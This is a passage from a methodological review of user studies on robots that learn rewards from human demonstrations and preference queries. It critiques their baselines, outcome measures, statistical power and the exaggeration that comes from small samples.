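Two navigation studies also collected human feedback, but neither compared it with simulated answers. In *Promptable Behaviors*, Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2023) let people tell a robot in a simulated home what they want by using demonstrations, comparisons or language as alternatives, so the study doesn't test the combination. They report that, in a human evaluation, choosing between two groups of trajectories was 17.8% more effective than choosing between two single trajectories. All the trajectories in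 a group follow the same reward weights, which makes it easier to see how the groups are alike and how they differ.

Wang, Wang and Min (2022), in *Feedback-efficient Active Preference Learning for Socially Aware Robot Navigation*, combined demonstrations with comparisons to teach a robot to move among pedestrians. They gave 500 demonstrations themselves, using a keyboard in simulation. The robot also went through an exploration phase that rewarded it for reaching varied situations. Ten students and professionals in robotics then compared clips. Some clips came from the demonstrations, so the participants could mark a bad demonstration as bad. DemPref has no such check on its demonstrations unless it uses iterated correction.

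The raters gave 1,500 answers for this version and another 1,500 for a version without demonstrations or exploration. The table shows how each robot did in simulation. Discomfort is the share of time the robot spent too close to a pedestrian.

| Pedestrians | Discomfort, full version | Discomfort, answers only | Time, full version | Time, answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.018 | 0.029 | 25.3 s | 24.2 s |
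| 10 | 0.025 | 0.043 | 30.1 s | 28.7 s |
| 15 | 0.048 | 0.061 | 34.1 s | 31.9 s |

With the same number of human answers, the full version kept its distance better but took one or two seconds longer. This comparison is closer to a human test of DemPref's main claim than the Atari experiment, which never used human labels without demonstrations. However, Wang and colleagues removed the demonstrations and the exploration phase together, so the gain could come from either. The full version also required more human work. If a demonstration took 25 seconds, 500 of them took about three and a half hours, in addition to the 12 and a half hours needed to watch 1,500 pairs of 15-second clips once.

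Ten participants then walked around a physical robot without knowing which version was controlling it. Those who came close to the robot rated the full version as more comfortable and more natural, while those who kept farther away rated the versions almost equally comfortable. Wang and colleagues report no significance tests for these ratings. They credit the natural movement partly to the demonstrations. This is plausible because the exploration phase rewarded only variety, but checking it would have required a version with exploration and no demonstrations.

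## Comparison groups, outcome measures and sample sizes

The studies with people differ in what they compared, how they measured success and how many people took part.

| Study | People | Design | What it compared | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DemPref and IRL | 15 | Within-subjects | 1 demonstration and 15 queries; 5 demonstrations | Choice of the better robot and the preferred system |
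| Four learners on a Franka arm | 15, five per task | Within-subjects, one task each | A learner with three kinds of feedback; three existing methods | Regret; questionnaire |
| Two query rules | 15 on a screen, 12 with a Fetch arm | Within-subjects | Information gain; volume removal | Ease of each question |
| Queries that reveal what the robot knows | 10, then 10 others | Within-subjects | Information gain; the combined rule | Ease; when people stopped answering |
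| CRED | 25 | Within-subjects | Three ways to generate queries | Accuracy on an instructed preference |
| Informed prior and explanations | 12 | Within-subjects, two by two | Each part present or absent | Normalised reward on instructed objectives |
| Requests for new demonstrations | 12 | Within-subjects | Three ways of asking | Change in normalised reward |
| Noise calibration in a grid | 7 | Everyone gave demonstrations and comparisons | Fitted coefficients; a default of 1 | Regret under a known reward |
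| Atari games | Contractors | Same learner, different labels | Human labels; simulated labels | Game score |
| Robot among pedestrians | 10 who compared clips, 10 who walked near the robot | Two versions of one learner | Answers with demonstrations and exploration; answers alone | Discomfort in simulation; ratings |

Only the pedestrian study used people's answers both with and without demonstrations, but it also changed the exploration phase between those two conditions, so none of these studies isolates what demonstrations add to queries.

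### Why beating demonstrations alone is not enough

A study that compares the combination of demonstrations and queries only with demonstrations alone cannot show how much the demonstrations contributed. Suppose a robot scores 40 out of 100 after demonstrations alone and 80 after demonstrations and queries. If queries alone would also have produced a score of 80, the demonstrations added nothing, but if queries alone would have produced 50, the demonstrations added 30 points. The study's result would be a 40-point gain in both cases.

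With simulated labels, Ibarz and colleagues ran their Atari learner on demonstrations alone, on preferences alone and on both. In Beamrider, Breakout and Pong, the combination beat demonstrations alone but did not significantly beat preferences alone. In Private Eye, the agent made no progress without demonstrations, but adding preferences to them seriously hurt its performance unless the software also created labels from the demonstrations. The combination's gain over one source therefore did not predict its gain over the other. With human labels, the researchers ran only the combined version.

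The DemPref study has the same gap, but that doesn't make its comparison unfair. Hoffman and Zhao (2020), in *A Primer for Conducting Experiments in Human–Robot Interaction*, advise researchers to state what they are comparing a new system to, and warn that reviewers often reject studies with a weak "strawman" baseline. Palan and colleagues stated their baseline, Bayesian IRL, which was a standard method. It was suitable for testing their claim that people would prefer DemPref to IRL, but not their claim that a demonstration reduces the number of queries needed.

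To measure what demonstrations and preference queries each contribute, a study needs one group that gives only demonstrations, one that answers only queries, and one that does both. The researchers also have to decide whether to match the last two groups on the number of queries or on time. Giving both groups the same 15 queries tests whether the demonstration adds anything. If the queries-only group instead gets extra queries to fill the time the other group spends demonstrating, the study tests whether a demonstration teaches the learner more than queries that take the same time. To find out how many queries a demonstration replaces, the researchers would also have to measure learning after every answer, not just at the end.

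### Ratings of the final behaviour

When only the person knows the true reward, the obvious way to check whether the robot learned it is to show the person the robot's behavior and ask for a rating. The rating covers everything the person cares about, including features the designers never programmed.

But a rating doesn't show why the behaviour was good or bad. In the DemPref study, a robot with the right reward function could still have performed poorly because its training in simulation went badly, and the participant could not have known that this was the cause. The researchers could have checked by calculating how much of the learned reward the robot earned. A low score would suggest that the problem was the training rather than the learned reward.

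Ratings also cover only the scenes shown, and people judge against their expectations. Someone who has never seen a robot arm move smoothly may rate a mediocre motion six out of seven because they don't know a better one was possible. Comparing two robots side by side reduces this problem because people judge both by the same standard, but the result shows only which robot is better, and both could be bad.

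### Regret on an instructed task

To calculate regret, researchers have to assign the reward, and the studies in the table did this with varying precision. Ghosal and colleagues displayed point values, which left nothing to interpret. Merker and colleagues listed objectives without weights, though the three example motions gave participants some idea of the intended trade-offs.

Regret allows a direct comparison with simulation because researchers can give a simulated user the same reward. It is therefore the best measure for testing whether a gain found in simulation holds when people supply the feedback.

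The drawback of assigning objectives is that participants don't have to work out what they want. Low regret therefore shows that the learner can recover an instruction from a person's feedback, which is easier than recovering a preference that the person is still forming.

The choice of reward can also favour one condition. The Atari study used the game score both to generate the simulated labels and to measure outcomes, which put human annotators with other goals at a disadvantage.

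### Predicting answers the learner has not seen

A third way to measure success is to ask each person some extra questions, withhold the answers from the learner, and check how often the learned reward function predicts them. This works when the true reward is private, and unlike a rating, it measures the learned reward function directly. None of the studies in the table used it as the main outcome.

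Researchers have to test every learner on the same questions. If they tested each learner on questions picked by its own rule, the learner that uses information gain would look better partly because its questions are easier to answer.

Even a perfect learner can't predict every answer, because people are inconsistent. If a person picks the better option 73% of the time, a learner that knows the true reward will be right 73% of the time, so a score of 70% would be close to the best possible. Researchers can estimate this limit by asking some questions twice. Someone who picks the better option 73% of the time gives the same answer on both occasions 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²), provided they don't remember their first answer.

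The measure is also imprecise for a single person. With 20 test questions and a true accuracy of 73%, chance alone moves the score by about 10 percentage points in either direction. Averaging over 15 people reduces this to less than 3 points, plus any variation between people.

A learned reward function can predict a user's held-out answers well and still lead to bad behaviour. The test questions usually compare ordinary motions, but the robot will search for the motion that the function rates highest, which may be unlike any of them. Researchers could check for some of these failures by including that motion in several test questions and by asking about new scenes. When the user has a private reward, held-out answers and ratings together would be much more informative than either alone.

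### How many people a study needs

Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers conventionally aim for 80%, which leaves a 20% risk of missing the effect. Bartlett, Edmunds and colleagues (2022), in *Have I Got the Power?*, trace this convention to the statistician Jacob Cohen, who thought this risk was a good balance with the usual 5% risk of a false positive.

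In a within-subjects study, power depends on the number of people and on the standardised difference (the d_z described earlier). If people rate one robot 1 point higher than the other on average, and the difference between each person's two ratings has a standard deviation of 2 points, d_z is 0.5, which researchers conventionally call medium.

The table gives approximate values for a paired t-test, the usual test for two scores from the same person.

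| People | Difference detectable with 80% power | Power if the difference is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.7 | 14% |
| 7 | 1.3 | 20% |
| 10 | 1.0 | 29% |
| 12 | 0.89 | 35% |
| 15 | 0.78 | 44% |
| 25 | 0.58 | 67% |
| 34 | 0.50 | 81% |

A study of 15 people is more likely to miss a medium difference than to find it. With a standard deviation of 2 points on a seven-point scale, one robot's true advantage would have to be about 1.6 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

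Within-subjects studies still need far fewer people than studies with separate groups. Bartlett and colleagues calculate that detecting a difference of 0.5 standard deviations between two groups takes 64 people in each, 128 in total, and that 30 in each would give a power of only about 47.5%. A within-subjects study can detect the same difference with 34 people if each person's two scores have a correlation of 0.5, and with fewer if the correlation is stronger. Merker and colleagues compared the workload of queries and guided demonstrations using separate groups of 12. This gave 80% power only for differences of about 1.2 standard deviations or more, so the comparison provides little evidence about mental effort.

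Small studies are adequate when effects are large and consistent. The same researchers' main experiment had 12 participants, and its reported F values correspond to standardised differences of about 3.3 for the informed prior and 2.4 for explanations. Five participants would probably have been enough to detect either effect. The doubts about that experiment concern its simulated demonstrations rather than its sample size.

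### Counting preferences

In some studies, participants say which of two systems they prefer. The exact sign test is the natural way to analyse these answers. It gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one if each participant were equally likely to prefer either system.

With 15 people, 12 to 3 is the narrowest split that reaches significance (p = 0.035). A split of 11 to 4 gives p = 0.12. If 70% of potential users prefer the new system, a study of 15 people has only a 30% chance of finding 12 or more who prefer it. If 80% prefer it, the chance is 65%. To reach 80% power, researchers would need about 50 people in the first case and 20 in the second.

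The Franka study had five people per task. With five people, even a unanimous result isn't significant in a test that counts only the direction of each difference (p = 0.0625). The study's significant results within single tasks come from tests that also use the size of each difference and assume that the differences follow a bell curve. The researchers checked that assumption with plots, but five values are too few to show whether it holds.

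Hoffman and Zhao describe a hypothetical roboticist who shows a video to five students, hears from four that they would trust the robot, and concludes that the design works. They ask whether five people are enough and whether 80% is a high number. Five people are too few, because an exact 95% confidence interval for four out of five runs from 28% to 99%.

### A reconstruction of the DemPref result

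Palan and colleagues report p = 0.0201 for both of their comparison questions, from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. They do not give the counts, but readers can reconstruct likely ones.

The Wilcoxon test ranks people's differences by size. If participants could only name one system or the other, all the differences are the same size, and the test reduces to counting how many people chose each system. For 12 out of 15, the standard approximation gives

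z = (12 − 7.5) / √(15/4) = 2.32, and so p = 0.0201.

This matches the reported value to four decimal places. Neighbouring splits are far off, at 0.071 for 11 to 4 and 0.0045 for 13 to 2. The same split on both questions would also explain the identical p-values. The reconstruction could still be wrong, because the paper doesn't specify how participants recorded their answers, and a graded scale could have produced the same p-value by coincidence.

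If it is right, the evidence is weaker than it appears. The approximation is inaccurate for so few people, and the exact sign test gives p = 0.035. If one more participant had chosen IRL instead of DemPref, the result would not have been significant. The 95% confidence interval for the share of people who prefer DemPref runs from about 52% to 96%, so the data are compatible with anything from a bare majority to near-unanimity.

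The second question adds little independent support. Someone who thinks one robot did the task better will usually want to use the system that trained it, so the same 12 people may well have given both answers.

None of this suggests the result is false. Palan and colleagues predicted its direction, and participants had an obvious reason to prefer DemPref, since many IRL robots never reached for the goal. It is reasonable to conclude that most people in this setting would prefer DemPref to IRL, but not to estimate what proportion would.

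### No detected difference does not mean no difference

Participants' ratings of how easy the two systems were to train did not differ significantly (p = 0.297). If this came from a paired t-test, the observed difference was about 0.28 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.8 standard deviations in favour of the higher-rated system to 0.3 in favour of the other. One system could therefore be a good deal easier to use, and this study would often have failed to detect it.

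To show that two systems are about equally easy, researchers have to choose beforehand the smallest difference that would matter, then show that the true difference is probably smaller. If they choose 0.5 standard deviations, the usual test requires the whole 90% confidence interval to lie between −0.5 and 0.5. With 15 people, the observed difference has to be less than about 0.05 for the interval to fit. With 12 people, the interval is too wide even if the observed difference is zero. Even if the systems were truly equal, a study would need about 36 people for an 80% chance of passing the test.

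In a study by Merker and colleagues, having an explanation did not make participants feel significantly better able to tell the robot what it needed to learn (p = 0.113). This does not rule out a sizable effect. The reported F value corresponds to a standardised difference of 0.5, which a study of 12 people detects only about a third of the time.

Participants' rankings of the four conditions also did not differ significantly (p = 0.231). The researchers had predicted that people would prefer having an explanation, but they used a Friedman test, which tests for any difference among the four conditions and so is less sensitive to that particular one. The two conditions with explanations had an average rank of 2.1 and the two without had 2.9, where 1 is best. A test of just this difference, reconstructed from the reported average ranks, gives p of about 0.06, which is still not significant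 but gives little reason to conclude that people don't care about explanations.

### Why significant results from small studies tend to be too large

When power is low, a study reaches significance only if its sample happens to show an unusually large effect. Suppose 70% of people truly prefer a new system, and many teams each test it on 15 people. Only teams that find at least 12 people in favour get a significant result, so the significant results all show a preference of at least 80%, and they average 84%.

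Significant results for ratings can also overstate the true difference. With 15 people, the observed difference has to exceed 0.55 standard deviations to be significant, so if the true difference is 0.5, every significant result in the right direction overstates it. *Crisis Ahead?* (2022), a review of replication problems in research on people and robots, discusses this effect, commonly called the "winner's curse". Journals make it worse when they favour positive results, because studies with smaller estimates then go unpublished.

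Testing many outcomes also raises the chance of a false positive. According to the same review, five independent tests at the usual 5% level have a 23% chance of producing at least one. Participants in the DemPref study answered six questions. If the answers were independent, the chance would be 26%, but they were surely related, which lowers it.

One way to correct for multiple tests is to divide the significance threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.025 for DemPref's two comparison questions. The reported p-value of 0.0201 is below this threshold, but the reconstructed exact value of 0.035 is not. This correction is stricter than necessary for two closely related questions, and some statisticians would not apply it to two hypotheses that the researchers stated separately.

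Another remedy is to write down the hypotheses before collecting data, as Hoffman and Zhao recommend. They compare inventing a hypothesis afterwards to drawing the target around the hole after shooting. Researchers can still explore their data if they label the results as exploratory and retest the interesting ones.

### Many answers from one person

Collecting more answers from each person makes that person's average more precise, but doesn't show how other people would respond. A statistical test that treats every answer as if it came from a different person can greatly exaggerate the evidence.

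In an invented version of the study that compared two query rules, 15 people each rate 15 questions from each rule, giving 225 ratings per rule. Three people find the information gain questions 2 points easier and the other 12 notice no difference, so the average difference is 0.4 points. Ratings also vary randomly from question to question, with a standard deviation of 1.5.

A test on the 225 ratings per rule would typically give p of about 0.008. A test on the 15 people's average differences would give about 0.14. The second test is the right one, because the gain comes from only three people, and another group of 15 might include none like them.

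Pooling the ratings can also understate the evidence, which happens when people differ a lot in how generously they rate but benefit about equally. Some people give high ratings to everything, which adds scatter to the pooled ratings but cancels out when each person's average for one rule is subtracted from their average for the other. The actual study reports p < 0.005 for ease on three tasks, apparently from a pooled test. Without each person's averages, readers can't tell whether the correct p-values would be higher or lower, though the agreement between tasks is reassuring.

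Ghosal and colleagues had 35 trials from seven people. Even if all seven did better with fitted coefficients, an exact sign test with one result per person would give p = 0.016. The reported value of 0.0001 must come from a test that used the size of the gains or treated the trials as independent.

The Atari study has an even smaller effective sample. It collected thousands of human labels per game but included only one training run with human labels, whereas the researchers report variation across three runs for their other experiments. Reinforcement learning results can differ a lot between runs, so for any single game, a gap in results between human and simulated labels could partly reflect an unlucky run.

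Merker and colleagues avoided the problem in their main analysis. They averaged each participant's results over two tasks and compared conditions within each person.

### How common these problems are

Bartlett and colleagues examined papers from two human–robot interaction conferences, HRI 2020 and RO-MAN 2019. Of the 68 papers that reported experiments with people, only five reported a power analysis, all from HRI 2020. Two of those five calculated power after the study, too late to influence how many people took part.

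The other three papers described five studies. Four had more participants than they needed: three needed 32 and had 47, 51 and 72, and one needed 73 and had 99. The fifth had 49 participants, and its requirement appears only as "<250". So researchers who calculate the sample size they need usually seem able to recruit enough people, though those who expect trouble recruiting may be less likely to do the calculation.

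Palan and colleagues mention no power analysis when they describe their 15 participants, and neither do Merker and colleagues when they describe the 12 in their study seven years later.

*Crisis Ahead?* concludes that studies of people and robots often have the same weaknesses that caused trouble in psychology, including small samples, little theory and incompletely reported results. In psychology, a large project tried to replicate 100 published findings and confirmed only 39. The review cites an average effect size in social psychology of r = 0.21, or a standardised difference of about 0.43. A within-subjects study would need roughly 45 people to detect an effect of that size with 80% power.

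That figure is a sensible guide for questions about people's reactions, such as whether a system feels easy or whether they would use it again, but it is probably too pessimistic for measures of learning. An algorithm that learns little from most of a person's answers can be far worse than one that uses them well, and the difference will appear for almost every participant, as it did with the informed prior.

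Bartlett and colleagues accept small studies with less than 80% power when participants are hard to recruit or the study is a first step towards a larger one, provided that researchers report the power and word their conclusions cautiously. They also point out that participants in small studies give their time to research that may not be able to answer its question.

### The case against demanding large samples

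In *Effect confirmed, patient dead*, a reply to Hoffman and Zhao, Fischer (2020) objects to making large samples the standard. Hoffman and Zhao's example study has 64 participants per condition. Fischer argues that such numbers would almost rule out research outside the laboratory, since many workplaces have fewer employees than that and a school class has only 20 to 30 children. She adds that people and circumstances in a shopping mall vary so much that researchers would have to record and analyse hundreds of interactions.

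Laboratories can recruit 64 people per condition, but Fischer points out that the volunteers tend to be students and staff with an interest in technology. They expect to meet a robot and have nothing else to do. She thinks many careful experiments, however large, would fail to replicate with other people or tasks because researchers don't yet understand how such differences matter. She would therefore not make replication the field's first priority.

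Six of the 15 people in the DemPref study had worked with robots before, and the participants in the Franka study came from a university campus and had an average age of 25. Recruiting twice as many similar people would narrow the confidence intervals, but it wouldn't show how a retired person with a new kitchen robot would cope with the controls.

But Fischer defends small samples as necessary for research in realistic settings, whereas these studies took place in laboratories or on screens, with tasks that the researchers had chosen. The figure of 64 per condition also applies to separate groups. If 25 employees at a workplace each try both systems, the study has 80% power to detect a difference of 0.58, which is smaller than any of the studies of 10 to 15 people could detect with the same power.
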